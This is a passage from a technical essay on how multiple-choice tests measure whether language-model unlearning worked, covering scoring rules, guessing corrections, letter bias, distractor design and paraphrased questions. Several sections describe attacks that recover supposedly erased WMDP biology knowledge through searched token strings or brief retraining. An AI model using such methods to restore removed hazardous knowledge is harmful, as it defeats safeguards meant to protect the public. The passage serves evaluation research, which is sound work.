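Letter scoring picks B, so the tester records that the model still knows the fact, but text scoring picks Nadella, which the tester records as not knowing it. Nadella's name is the least probable of the four, but once the model has produced the first token, the rest are nearly certain, which raises the average per token. Without the length adjustment, text scoring would have picked Tim Cook, just ahead of Musk.

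The four letters together have a probability of only 0.09, so this model would probably start an unconstrained reply with some other token, perhaps a line break. Letter scoring ignores this, which helps testers find knowledge in a model whose output is damaged but is a drawback if they want to know what a user would see.

The model's task also differs between the scoring rules. With letter scoring, the model can compare the options and rule some out, but it has to match the right name to its letter. With text scoring, the prompt leaves out the options, and a name that is common in text generally has an advantage whatever the question.

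### How the rule changes the verdict on RMU and NPO

Feng and colleagues compared scoring rules on Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, and on versions of it unlearned with RMU and NPO. They used the first 100 questions from each WMDP subject. Instead of plain accuracy, they measured how easily they could push the model to the right answer. For each question, a program searched for a short string of tokens that would make the model answer correctly when added to the prompt. They counted a success if a short enough string did the job. On the biology questions, which both methods had targeted, the success rates moved like this:

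| What counts as a right answer | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| The right letter beats the other three letters | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| The right letter beats every other token in the vocabulary | Much lower | Much lower |
| The model writes out the text of the right answer | Lower | Higher |

A tester who used only the top row would conclude that neither method did much, and one who used only the middle row would conclude that both worked. The bottom row suggests that RMU worked and NPO made things worse.

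The gap between the top two rows is probably due to format as much as knowledge. If unlearning makes a model begin its replies with stray symbols, the right letter can be less probable than those symbols but still more probable than the other letters.

The small reductions in the top row are weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than they look, because the string added by the search might simply have pushed the model to the right letter. Picking one of four letters takes two bits of information, and a string of up to five tokens from a vocabulary of nearly 32,000 can carry about 75 bits. Feng and colleagues raise the same objection to an attack by other researchers, which puts a single 100-token string in front of every question. They estimate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits, slightly more than needed to encode the right letters for 55% of WMDP's biology questions.

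The result for NPO in the bottom row isn't stable either. Another measure is how many tokens of the right answer the search could extract per token of added text, where a lower ratio means the answer is harder to extract. On the biology questions, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original model, 1.25 after RMU and 1.58 after NPO. By this measure, NPO made written answers harder to extract, even though it raised the success rate.

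The scoring rule also made a large difference under the 100-token attack, where accuracy on the biology questions was 53.9% under letter scoring but 26.3% when the researchers checked what the model wrote. Similarly, brief retraining on harmless data brought the unlearned models' accuracy back to about the original level under letter scoring, but not under text scoring, particularly for NPO. Either the attacks had mostly restored the ability to pick letters, or the knowledge was there and the models still couldn't put it into words. The scores don't show which explanation is right, so a tester who reports a multiple-choice result should at least state the scoring rule and preferably give results under more than one.

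### Correcting for lucky guesses

If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses evenly among *m* options on the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*. Solving for *k* gives the standard correction for guessing:

*k* = (accuracy − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*).

If a model scores 40% on questions with four options, *k*, the share it can answer without guessing, is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%. Out of 100 questions, it answers 20 that way and guesses 20 of the other 80 correctly.

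Correcting for guessing matters most when comparing a model before and after unlearning. The name-swapping method that Sun and colleagues tested cut accuracy on five-option questions from 74.3% to 36.7%. After correction, the drop is from 68% to 21%, so less than a third of the knowledge survived, rather than the half that the uncorrected scores suggest.

The formula treats each answer as either known or a random guess among all the options. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question, and then guesses, scores 50% on average. The formula converts this to 33% known, though the model can't identify any answer with certainty. A test that mixes formats also needs a separate correction for each one, because the chance score differs. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests each claim to be unlearned with multiple-choice,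 true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and assertion–reason questions. Guessing gets half of the true-or-false questions right on average, but almost none of the fill-in-the-blank ones.

Guessing also adds noise. The standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that guesses among four options, it is about 4.3 percentage points on 100 questions and 1.2 points on 1,300, roughly the size of WMDP's biology set. A score within two standard errors of chance is compatible with pure guessing, which means anywhere from 16% to 34% on 100 questions and from 22.6% to 27.4% on 1,300. The WMDP paper reports 31.2% for RMU on biology, which is low but still above chance. Corrected for guessing, that score implies the model knows about 8% of the answers.

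Correcting a four-option score for guessing increases its standard error by a third. An accuracy of 40% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.9 points, so the corrected estimate of 20% known has a standard error of 6.5 points, and the true share could plausibly be from 7% to 33%. The uncertainty is larger still if several questions concern the same person or event, because the model may well forget or retain those facts together.

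### A model that always answers "A"

If the right answers on a four-option test are spread evenly over the letters, a model that answers "A" every time scores 25%, whatever it knows. So even on a large test, an accuracy of 25% doesn't show that the model is ignorant of the answers.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, showed that reordering the options can change the unlearning score. They defined this score as 100 minus the percentage of right answers, so a higher score looks like better forgetting. When they moved the right option from A to D, the score for gradient difference rose from 76 to 100, and the score for plain gradient ascent also reached 100. The models were the same before and after the move, so the extra points did not come from forgetting. Liao and colleagues attribute the jump to a strong bias toward A in models that produce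 near-identical gibberish for every question.

That explanation fits the numbers, but the researchers' suggestion that most of the right answers had been at A does not. A model that always picks A would then have been mostly right and scored close to zero. A score of 76 means 24% accuracy, which is what such a model gets if about a quarter of the right answers are at A. If the researchers moved those answers to D and left the others alone, no right answer remained at A, and accuracy fell to zero.

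Ordinary models have a milder version of the same problem. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that changing the order of the options or the position of the right one usually shifted scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, by more than five points. Models did best when the right answer came first. Strong recent models are less affected. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which used questions from the American law school admission test, shuffling the options changed 0.5% to 6.2% of frontier models' answers but 25% to 30% of small models' answers. The small models switched from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, so their accuracy stayed about the same. Unlearning experiments mostly use small models, so individual answers in them are less reliable than average scores.

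The remedy for a model's bias toward a particular letter is to ask each question several times, rotating the options so that each one appears once under every letter. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, define the flip rate as the share of questions for which the content of the model's chosen option changes between rotations. A model that always answers "A" therefore flips on every question, because a different option appears under A each time.

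Rotation alone does not expose such a model, since its accuracy over the four orders is still exactly 25%. The tester also has to look at how the answers to each question hang together. The models in this table are hypothetical, and all of them average 25%:

| Model | Questions right in all four orders | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 0% | 100% |
| Guesses afresh every time | About 0.4% | About 98% |
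| Keeps a quarter of the facts and has a fixed wrong answer for every other question | 25% | 0% |

Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that the flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95). A model that lacks the facts will therefore also flip a lot, so a high flip rate alone is not a sign of hidden knowledge. The questions that a model gets right in every order are more informative, because a model that guesses independently each time has only a 1 in 256 chance of doing that with four options.

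A tester can also correct for a model's preference for a letter. One correction that Ok and colleagues study divides each letter's probability by the model's average probability for that letter, estimated on a separate sample of questions. Suppose a model gives A an average probability of 0.90 and C an average of 0.04. On a question where C is right, it gives A 0.86 and C 0.10. Letter scoring records the answer as A. After division, A has 0.96 and C has 2.5, so the corrected answer is C. If this happens on most questions, the unlearned model can still identify the right option, but this ability was hidden by its bias toward A. The models in their study had not undergone unlearning, so how often the correction would recover "forgotten" answers is still unknown.

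### Scores below chance, and averages that hide survivors

Suppose an unlearned model averages 5% over all four rotations of 100 questions. A preference for one letter can't explain this score, because it would give exactly 25%. A score so far below chance means that the model's choices depend on which option is right. The model must still hold information that separates the right option from the others, even though that information now makes it less likely to choose the right one.

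Gradient ascent and NPO could well produce this pattern, since both lower the probability of the right answer and nothing in either method stops the drop at the level of a model that never learned it. Kaleem found the same kind of overshoot in his small models when he measured the probability of a person's birth city. If the model reliably ranks the right option last, the information is also still usable, because anyone who knows this can get every question right by picking the option ranked last. A score of 5% therefore indicates worse forgetting than a score of 25%.

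The inference fails if the options weren't rotated. The models that Liao and colleagues tested scored zero only because no right answer remained under the letter they favoured. The inference can also fail if wrong options look more plausible than the right one, since they can mislead a model that doesn't know the fact. The next section covers how testers choose wrong options. Training on a particular falsehood can also make the inference fail, because the model may pick that falsehood whenever it is an option. To check for this, the tester can compare the right option with the other wrong options. If the model gives the right option a lower probability than wrong ones it has no reason to favour, it is avoiding the right answer.

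If a model avoids the correct answer on some questions, its low score there can hide what it still knows on others. A model that still knows 20 of 100 facts and is right on only 5 of the other 80 scores 25%, which looks like complete forgetting. The correction for guessing would then give an estimate of zero known facts.

An average score can hide facts that survived unlearning, even without avoidance. When Sun and colleagues tested name-swapping, accuracy fell from 100% to 18% for one pair of people but rose from 49% to 72% for another, so the multiple-choice questions showed no sign of forgetting for the second pair. Chance may explain part of the rise, because there were few questions about that pair (the percentages fit 19 and then 28 correct answers out of 39). Still, someone in that pair who had asked for erasure couldn't tell from the overall average whether it had worked for them.

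### How evenly does the model spread its probability?

Accuracy depends only on the top option. Entropy takes in the probabilities of all of them:

*H* = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*),

where *P*(*c*) is the probability of option letter *c* after the tester rescales the letters' probabilities to add up to 1. Entropy is zero if one option has all the probability, and at its maximum, ln *m*, if all *m* options are equally probable. With five options the maximum is 1.61. A model that confidently answers "A" to everything has an entropy near zero, which distinguishes it from a model with no preference even if both score at chance.

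Sun and colleagues used entropy to distinguish removed knowledge from knowledge hidden by false information. Each question offered the right answer, a false answer from the passages used to train the name-swapping method, and three other false answers. The table also includes their own method, DF-MCQ.

| Model | Accuracy | Entropy | Average probability of the planted false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
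| Original | 74.3% | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Name-swapping (WHP+) | 36.7% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| DF-MCQ | 18.9% | 1.61 | 0.20 |

A model would have an entropy of 1.10 if it split its probability evenly among three options and gave the other two none. The name-swapping method had increased the model's uncertainty and shifted probability toward the planted answer, without making all five options equally likely.

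DF-MCQ reached the maximum, but its training aims at precisely that. For every person to be forgotten, the researchers had a language model write 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. They then minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the model's probabilities over the options and a flat distribution. For *m* options, this divergence works out as

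D_KL(*P* ‖ flat) = ln *m* − *H*.

Minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing the entropy, so neither the high entropy nor the chance-level accuracy is independent evidence of removal. The test questions were new, so the result does show that the flattening carried over to other multiple-choice questions about the same people.

Results on knowledge the model was supposed to keep suggest that DF-MCQ partly changed how the model handles the multiple-choice format. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about non-personal material from the same Wikipedia pages fell from 76.7% to 63.2%. On open questions about the same kind of material, the ROUGE-L score barely changed (59.6 before and 60.5 after).

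Yes-or-no questions are a somewhat more independent test, because DF-MCQ doesn't train on them. But a model that always says yes can produce misleading scores on them, just as one that always answers "A" can on multiple-choice questions. After name-swapping, the model said yes every time the researchers proposed the right answer, which would look like perfect knowledge if it hadn't also said yes to every false answer. The DF-MCQ model said yes to 78% of right answers, 58% of false answers from the name-swapping passages and 66% of other false answers. Sun and colleagues conclude from its high entropy on these questions that it doesn't know the answers, yet it accepted right answers more often than false ones. With only 23 questions that proposed the right answer, the difference could be chance, or the right answers may have sounded more plausible, since a name can hint at a nationality.

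Such hints also give reason to doubt that maximum entropy is the right target. A model that had never read about Benedetto Varchi might still assign Florence a higher probability than New York as his birthplace. If the goal is to match a reference model, the unlearned model should have the same entropy as that model, which may be well below the maximum.

### Adding an "I don't know" option

When a question has only four ordinary options, a model that doesn't know the fact has to guess. To avoid this, *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) added "I don't know" as a fifth option to WMDP's biology questions and counted how often the model picked it, but found that the count is easy to misread.

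They first put "I don't know" at E in every question. Models unlearned with methods based on gradient ascent, including NPO, picked it far more often than the others did, as though they recognised that they had lost the knowledge. The researchers then replaced the words at E with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. The same models still picked E at similarly high rates. When the researchers shuffled the position of the added option, the preference disappeared:

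| Method | Picked "I don't know" | Picked the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 19.2% | 17.7% |
| SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO | 20.8% | 19.9% |

With five options, random choice gives 20%. These models had been picking a position, and what the option said made almost no difference.

Gu and colleagues trace the habit to the first token of the reply. After gradient ascent or NPO, the models put nearly all their probability on a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones, and very little on the right answer. This made entropy over the whole vocabulary very low. Sun and colleagues measured entropy over the option letters alone. A model can put nearly all its probability on a meaningless symbol and still give the option letters equal probabilities, so a tester who reports entropy needs to state which tokens it covers.

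A low count of "I don't know" answers is just as hard to interpret. The original model picked "I don't know" on 3.3% of the questions, and the model unlearned with RMU picked it on only 8.8%, although RMU had removed much of its ability to answer them. The RMU figure also varied far more with small changes to the prompt's format, with a standard deviation of 12.1 compared with 1.1 for the original model. Gu and colleagues then trained the RMU model to move its internal activity toward the pattern that accompanies a refusal. The resulting model declined 61% of the open questions but picked "I don't know" on only 7.2% of the multiple-choice ones. Its tendency to decline open questions evidently did not carry over to picking an option that says the same thing.

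## What changes when the wrong options are chosen at random?

A multiple-choice score depends on the wrong options as well as on the model. Most forget sets start out as texts or open questions, so the tester has to supply the wrong options, and changing them can move the same model's score from 25% to nearly 90%.

Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, give an example of poorly chosen wrong options. The question is how the writer Yun's father influenced her works on leadership. The options are that he discourages her from writing, focuses solely on technical skills, provides practical examples of leadership, or has no influence. Someone who has never heard of Yun can answer this, because the question implies that he influenced her and only one option mentions leadership. Miao and colleagues conclude that even a model that has completely forgotten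 the forget set may still score above chance.

### Where the wrong options come from

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a dataset called Random Birthdays by pairing randomly generated names with randomly generated birth years. One of its questions asks when Aidan Li was born, and the answer is 1965. Here are four ways to choose the distractors, with invented options for each:

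| Source of the distractors | Possible options beside 1965 |
|---|---|
| Random draw from all answers in the test set | Accra, historical fiction, 1936 |
| Random draw from answers of the same type | 1936, 1958, 1994 |
| A language model writes plausible ones | 1960, 1970, 1972 |
| Near misses | 1961, 1963, 1968 |

Drawing the wrong options at random from all answers takes one line of code and no judgement, but it is a poor way to build a whole test, for reasons given below.

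The tester can only draw wrong options of the same type after identifying which answers are years, which are cities and so on. This is easy in a dataset containing only birthdays, because any other person's birth year will do. The actual options for Aidan Li (1961, 1958, 1965 and 1994) look as if they were drawn this way, but Deeb and Roger don't say how they chose them. In Sun and colleagues' test of name-swapping, the planted false answer was also another person's answer, but it wasn't a neutral distractor because the method had trained the model to give it.

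Several unlearning tests use a language model to write the wrong options. In *PPU-Bench*, Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) test models that accept images as well as text, but half of their questions are text only. They gave GPT-5.4-mini a question and its answer and asked for four short options: the right answer, two wrong but plausible answers in the same category, and either "I don't know" or "None of the above".

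This recipe makes the chance level uncertain. A model that never picks the last option is guessing among three, so it scores 33% without knowing anything. On the text-only questions, gradient difference cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 60.2% to 31.2% when the target was sensitive facts about public figures. After correction for guessing, the unlearned model still knows about 8% of the answers if chance is 25%, but there is no sign that it knows any if chance is 33%.

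Near misses are wrong answers that are as close as possible to the right one. Deeb and Roger's second dataset, Years, covers events of the twentieth century. Its sample question asks when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and offers 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978.

Unlike years, cities and people have no obvious measure of closeness. *Knowledge Questions from Knowledge Graphs* (2016) used a database of facts to estimate how easily people would confuse each wrong option with the right answer. Crowd workers chose which of two wrong options was more confusing, and the estimate agreed with the majority on 76% of 400 questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. It is likely to do worse on ordinary questions, because these 400 were the ones out of 10,000 with the largest estimated difference between the two options.

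### A model that remembers only the decade

Suppose unlearning has removed Aidan Li's exact birth year from a model but left the information that he was born in the 1960s. The model then rules out every option from another decade and guesses among the rest.

If the tester draws three distractors evenly from ten decades, all three fall outside the 1960s with probability 0.9³, or 73%, and the model is then certain to be right. Otherwise it has to guess between two, three or four options. Averaging over these cases gives

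expected score = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*) / (*m* × *p*),

where *m* is the number of options and *p* is the chance that the model fails to rule out a given distractor. With *m* = 4 and *p* = 0.1, this is (1 − 0.9⁴)/(4 × 0.1), or about 86%. If all three distractors are other years from the 1960s, the model can't rule out any of them and scores 25%.

| What the model still knows | Random years | Years from the same decade |
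|---|---|---|
| The exact year | 100% | 100% |
| Only the decade | 86% | 25% |
| Nothing | 25% | 25% |

So random options detect approximate knowledge of a fact, while near misses test for the exact fact. A tester who used only random years would correct the 86% for guessing and report that the model knows 81% of the birth years, when it knows none of them. If the tester used only near misses, they would report complete forgetting, although the model can still place everyone in the right decade.

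Adding more random options doesn't fix this. With ten options, chance falls to 10%, but the model that remembers the decade still scores 65%. Asking again with new random distractors doesn't fix it either. Over five draws, a model with no trace of the fact gets every answer right about once in a thousand times, but a model that remembers the decade does so 47% of the time. Five correct answers in a row are therefore good evidence that the model retained some information about the date, but they don't reliably show that it remembers the exact year.

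It's tempting to call one of these tests the correct one, but that depends on what counts as the information. Deeb and Roger define removal as

*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0.

*Y* is the right answer, treated as something that could have been different, *U*(*θ*) is the parameters after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In plain terms, if the right answer had been different, the unlearned parameters would not have been predictably different.

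Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Because general knowledge already rules out absurd dates, they restrict the definition to questions like this, which are practically impossible to guess. But a model that remembers only "the 1940s" meets the definition when *Y* is either 1948 or 1949, and fails it when *Y* could be any year of the century. Picking out one year from a hundred equally likely ones takes about 6.6 bits of information. Knowing the decade provides half of that, so wrong options from the same decade test only for the other half.

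### How random options give the answer away

On random options, a model with no trace of the fact can score much higher than the 25% assumed in the decade example if something other than the fact separates the right option from the wrong ones.

The worst case is when the wrong options are drawn from all the answers in the test set. Suppose the set has four equally common types of answer, such as years, cities, occupations and prizes. If the question is "When was Aidan Li born?", a model with no information about him can still rule out every option that isn't a year. Each distractor has a one in four chance of being a year, so *p* = 0.25 in the formula above, and the model scores 68%. Ruling out options of the wrong type is presumably also why the original model generally did better when Thaker and colleagues replaced a wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2".

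Matching the types removes this cue, but the options can still differ in other ways:

- A detailed right answer may stand out among short wrong ones.
- If the tester asks who runs Tesla and offers Elon Musk beside three managers of small companies, a model may pick Musk because he is the only name it has often seen.
- The name "Benedetto Varchi" gives Florence away if the other cities are Accra, Astana and New York, but hardly helps if they are Rome, Siena and Venice.

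These cues raise the score of a model that never knew the fact, so they make successful unlearning look like failure. The tester can reduce them by drawing the wrong options from people of similar fame, period and country. But each restriction makes the random options more like near misses, and so less able to detect coarse remnants of the fact.

Another person's answer may also be true of the target, since two authors may write in the same language or have won the same prize. The tester therefore has to check every draw against the facts. Deeb and Roger found a related mistake in an early version of Random Birthdays, where a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, so questions about those names had more than one right answer. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, which reversed their finding that retraining recovered most of the birthdays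 after two of the unlearning methods.

Random options are easy to replace. Repeating the test with new distractors from several random seeds shows how much the score depends on a particular draw. Changing the distractors matters most for methods that train a model on false answers. One method that Deeb and Roger tested takes each wrong option of a question and trains the model on a sentence stating it as fact. If the test then offers the same wrong options, accuracy falls whether or not the model still knows the correct answer. New distractors remove those false answers from the test, which makes it more likely to detect a fact the model has retained. The tester should also shuffle the positions of the options in every draw, because of the letter preferences described in the previous section.

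### Showing the options without the question

A simple check is to hide the question and have the model choose from the options alone. If it scores above chance, the options contain a cue to the answer.

The most detailed evidence on this check comes from outside unlearning research. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, applied it to 11,990 four-option questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges. Without seeing the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose correctly 38.3% of the time. When shown each set of options in eight random orders, it was right all eight times for 1,419 sets, whereas random guessing would produce about 0.2 such sets.

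Simple cues explained little of this. Always picking the longest option was right 27.8% of the time, and picking the one with the most words was right 30.1% of the time. Searching Ukrainian legislation for the wording of each option did worse than chance. Ovcharov thinks the models recognised which option reads like real law. For example, one question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various". The two adjectives look alike in Ukrainian, but only the one in the right option is legal language, so anyone who knows the civil code can discard the wrong option without reading the question.

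That wrong option is a very near miss, but the answer still leaked because the examiner had altered a true statement into one that no statute contains. The wrong years in the question about Juan Carlos don't have this problem, because a year like 1973 is only wrong as the date of a particular event. The check also found no leak in LEXam, another set of law questions, whose options are mostly references such as "i and iii" to statements in the question. This check therefore matters much more for options that are complete claims, as many in WMDP are, than for bare dates.

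A preference for one letter can be mistaken for a leak. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions on a large subset of the examination, but it answered "A" 92% of the time, and A was right for 29% of that subset. Ovcharov corrects for this by rotating the right option through the four letters and adding the four accuracies, which sum to exactly 1 for a model that ignores the content. On 400 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 1.43 and GPT-5.6 reached 2.01, so GPT-5.6 chose the right answer about half the time without seeing the question.

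Ovcharov found that deleting the questions a model can answer blind works only for the model used to find them. After he removed every question that Haiku had got right in at least five of eight orders, Haiku's score on the remaining 8,128 fell to 20.4%, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0%. The other ten models he tried at that stage, including all the small ones, scored at most 1.5 points above what their letter preferences predicted.

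The problem can be substantial even in the small models that most unlearning experiments use. Ministral 8B, for example, scored 54% blind on a sample of the deleted questions. A tester should run the check on the model that will undergo unlearning, and repeat it for any new model.

A test can pass the options-only check and still be easy to guess, because the check hides the question and so can't detect words shared by the question and the right option. In the question about Yun's father, for example, part of the cue is that "leadership" appears in both.

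### Testing a model that never saw the facts

To detect such cues, the tester can give the complete questions to a model that never had a chance to learn the facts, and use its score as the baseline instead of 25%. If that model scores 45%, an unlearned model that also scores 45% shows no sign of knowing the facts, although the usual correction for guessing would imply that it knows 27% of them.

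In a stricter version of this control, the tester trains the never-taught model on some of the questions, with their answers, and tests it on questions about other people. The training teaches the model to use any cue that the questions share, even one it would have missed without training. Two studies ran this control and got quite different results.

In the Phi-1.5 experiment mentioned earlier, Feng and colleagues found that training on questions about some of TOFU's authors also raised accuracy on held-out questions. Their question set, TOFU-MCQ, has 2,000 generated questions, ten for each author, and they trained on 100, 200 or 500 of them. They attribute the gain to spurious correlations, patterns that let a model do better without knowing the facts.

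The result doesn't show where the patterns are. The right options may resemble one another in tone or length. The one about Yun's father, for example, is encouraging, and others may be too. The invented authors may also resemble one another, so learning about ten of them could make it easier to guess the answers about the rest. Some of the gain may come from a small model learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, although that alone can't lift it above chance if the answers are impossible to guess. The control also works only if the questions are split by author. Feng and colleagues describe the questions as about distinct people, but each author has ten questions, so a split by question would put the same author on both sides of the split.

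Deeb and Roger ran the same control with Random Birthdays. They took a model that had never learned the birthdays, trained it on questions about some of the people, and tested it on questions about the others. The highest accuracy they could get was 31.2%.

That is close to chance. Each part of the dataset has 157 questions, so guessing has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the best result from many training runs will usually be somewhat above average. Since Deeb and Roger don't say how they chose the wrong years, this control is also the main evidence that those years are harmless. If they had contained a strong pattern, the model would have had a good chance to learn it from the 628 training questions.

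The comparison doesn't prove that only written options give away the answer, because the two datasets also test different kinds of facts. Birth years assigned at random have no connection with names, whereas the details of a generated biography fit together in ways that can help a model guess. The comparison does show that it's possible to write a test on which a model can barely beat chance without knowing the facts, at least when the facts are this simple.

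For real facts, the nearest substitute for a model that was never taught them is usually one whose training ended before they became public. This works for recent events, but not for facts about Steve Jobs or the Salem witch trials.

### The case for plausible options and the case for random ones

Educational testing has long favoured plausible distractors (wrong options). A common rule is to discard any distractor that fewer than 5% of test-takers choose. *BERT-based distractor generation for Swedish reading comprehension questions using a small-scale dataset* (2021) applied this rule to distractors written by a language model for 102 questions. The rule rejected 39% of them, and only a third of the questions kept all three. One useless distractor raises a question's chance level from 25% to 33%, and two raise it to 50%. When applying the rule to unlearning tests, the tester should count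 the choices of a model that was never taught the facts, because a model that knows the answers avoids good distractors as well as bad ones.

A training experiment, also from outside unlearning research, suggests that avoiding very weak distractors matters more than finding the strongest ones. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) cut ten-option exam questions down to two options, trained models on them by rewarding right answers, and tested the models on the ten-option version. They ranked the wrong options by how often a model chose each one when it answered incorrectly.

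| Wrong option kept for training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest for that model | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Chosen at random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| The strongest for that model | 53.2% | 47.0% |

The random choice came close to the best one, but it was drawn from wrong options that already belonged to the question. That is closer to drawing at random from plausible answers than from other people's answers. A distractor's strength also depended on the model, since an option that is plausible to one model may not be to another. When Guo and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 to pick the strongest distractor, Llama's result fell to 51.1%, slightly worse than with random ones.

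Plausible wrong options also have to be invented, and a capable reader may be able to tell them from the real answer. Putting more effort into writing them can make this worse. When Ovcharov rewrote the wrong options in the judges' examination, accuracy with only the options shown fell to 16.8%. That is below chance, so the rewritten options still contained clues, which a model could exploit by avoiding whichever option looked most convincing.

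Even wrong options that are numerically close to the right answer can reveal it. If a tester picks each of three wrong years from just above or just below the right one, with equal probability, the right year tends to fall in the middle. A model that always picks the second-lowest year is then right 37.5% of the time without knowing the fact.

I think the best argument for drawing the wrong options at random from answers of the same type is that it keeps a model from working out the right answer from the options alone. Every option is the right answer for somebody, so if the right year and the wrong years all come from the same pool, no model can do better than 25% this way, however capable it is.

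 The drawback is the one in the decade example: a high score may reflect only a coarse remnant.

A tester can combine the two methods by choosing near misses from the pool of real answers instead of inventing them. For Aidan Li, the wrong options would be the birth years of three other people in the dataset who were also born in the 1960s. Asking the same questions with wrong options from the whole pool then shows whether the model has retained the decade. If it scores 25% on the close options and 86% on the wide ones, it has retained the decades but not the exact years.

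Whether that counts as forgetting depends on the fact. Few people would mind if a model could still give their approximate age. But if a patient asks a developer to remove a diagnosis of leukaemia, the unlearned model might no longer tell leukaemia from lymphoma but still pick cancer over asthma or a broken leg. A test whose wrong options were all similar to leukaemia would give this model a perfect unlearning score, yet the patient could reasonably object that it still reveals they have cancer.

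Choosing wrong options at random requires a pool of short, interchangeable answers, such as years, cities or diagnoses. It doesn't work for a question like how a father influenced his daughter's books, because other authors' answers would be about other parents and other books. Somebody has to write the wrong options for such questions, and the score means little until a model that was never taught the facts has taken the same test.

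## What do paraphrased questions measure, and how should the answers be combined?

A paraphrased question asks for the same fact as the original question in different words. It tests whether unlearning removed the fact or only made the model fail on the original wording. If a model fails the original question but answers a paraphrase correctly, and the answer is too specific to guess, unlearning did not remove the fact.

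One of the questions that Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, put to models is who was the first person executed in the Salem witch trials. The answer is Bridget Bishop. Here are some invented rewordings:

| Rewording | Fair paraphrase? |
|---|---|
| Which person did the Salem witch trials send to their death first? | Yes |
| Of all those put to death in the Salem witch trials, whose execution came first? | Yes |
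| Who was the first person accused in the Salem witch trials? | No, it asks for a different fact |
| Who was the first person executed for witchcraft? | No, without "Salem" the answer changes |
| Which woman named Bridget was the first person executed in the Salem witch trials? | No, it gives away half the answer |
| Was Bridget Bishop the first person executed in the Salem witch trials? | No, guessing is right half the time |

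A rewording that changes the question's meaning can make a model that knows the fact look as if it has forgotten it. If the rewording hints at the answer, a model can answer correctly even though it has forgotten the fact.

### Rules for writing paraphrases

*SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) gives the most explicit rules for paraphrasing. To test its own unlearning method, the paper had a GPT model write one paraphrase of each TOFU question and left the reference answers unchanged. Each paraphrase had to keep the exact meaning and the type of question (who, what, when), without adding or removing information. It also had to change the sentence structure, share as few words as possible with the original and copy no more than three words in a row. It could not swap a concept such as genre or profession for a related one.

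These rules are in tension, because the fewer words a paraphrase is allowed to share with the original, the more likely it is to use a near-synonym with a slightly different meaning.

Choi and colleagues checked the 1,017 paraphrases with automatic measures. The average ROUGE-L overlap with the original was 0.50, so much of the wording had changed. To compare meaning, they used a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The average similarity was 0.93 out of a maximum of 1.

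Two of the three example paraphrases nevertheless seem to break the rules. One original question asks for the name of an author born in Taipei on 05/11/1991, and the paraphrase gives the date as May 11. But TOFU's answer to a similar question gives 08/09/1956 as 8 September, putting the day first, so the Taipei author was probably born on 5 November. Another question asks what Hsiao Yun-Hwa identifies as in terms of gender. The paraphrase asks how the author would "classify herself", which suggests that the author is a woman, though the original question doesn't indicate the author's gender.

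An average similarity score is unlikely to reveal a swapped month or a stray pronoun. It is better to have a careful reader compare the paraphrase with the source text and check that the answer is still the same. To find paraphrases that hint at the answer, the tester can put them to a model that was never taught the facts.

### Rewording also makes questions harder for the original model

Choi and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learn TOFU's facts and then unlearn 1% of them (40 questions). A GPT model judged the answers. The methods they tested included PDU, which was also in the SUITE comparison.

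| Questions and model | Right in the original wording | Right when reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set, original model | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Forget set, after PDU | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| Retain set, original model | 90.0% | 56.8% |
| Real authors, original model | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| World facts, original model | 80.3% | 79.5% |

In the original wording, the PDU model got about a tenth as many forget-set questions right as the original model did. When the questions were reworded, it got nearly three quarters as many right (36.7% against 50%). A tester should always put the same paraphrases to both models, because the 36.7% alone would understate how much of the original model's accuracy remained.

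The gap doesn't appear everywhere. When the forget set was 10% of the facts, PDU scored 0.9% in the original wording and 1.3% on paraphrases. The method's settings may matter more than the method itself, because the researchers chose them using scores on the original wording. A method tuned on one set of questions will tend to look better on those than on others.

The original model's score also matters when reading results from UGBench, a benchmark that Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) present in *Erasing Without Remembering*. They tested 13 unlearning methods and concluded that existing methods fail to generalise to reworded questions. This table shows some of their results for LLaMA2-7B after it unlearned 5% of TOFU. PERMU is their own method, which trains a model towards the predictions it makes when noise obscures key words in the question.

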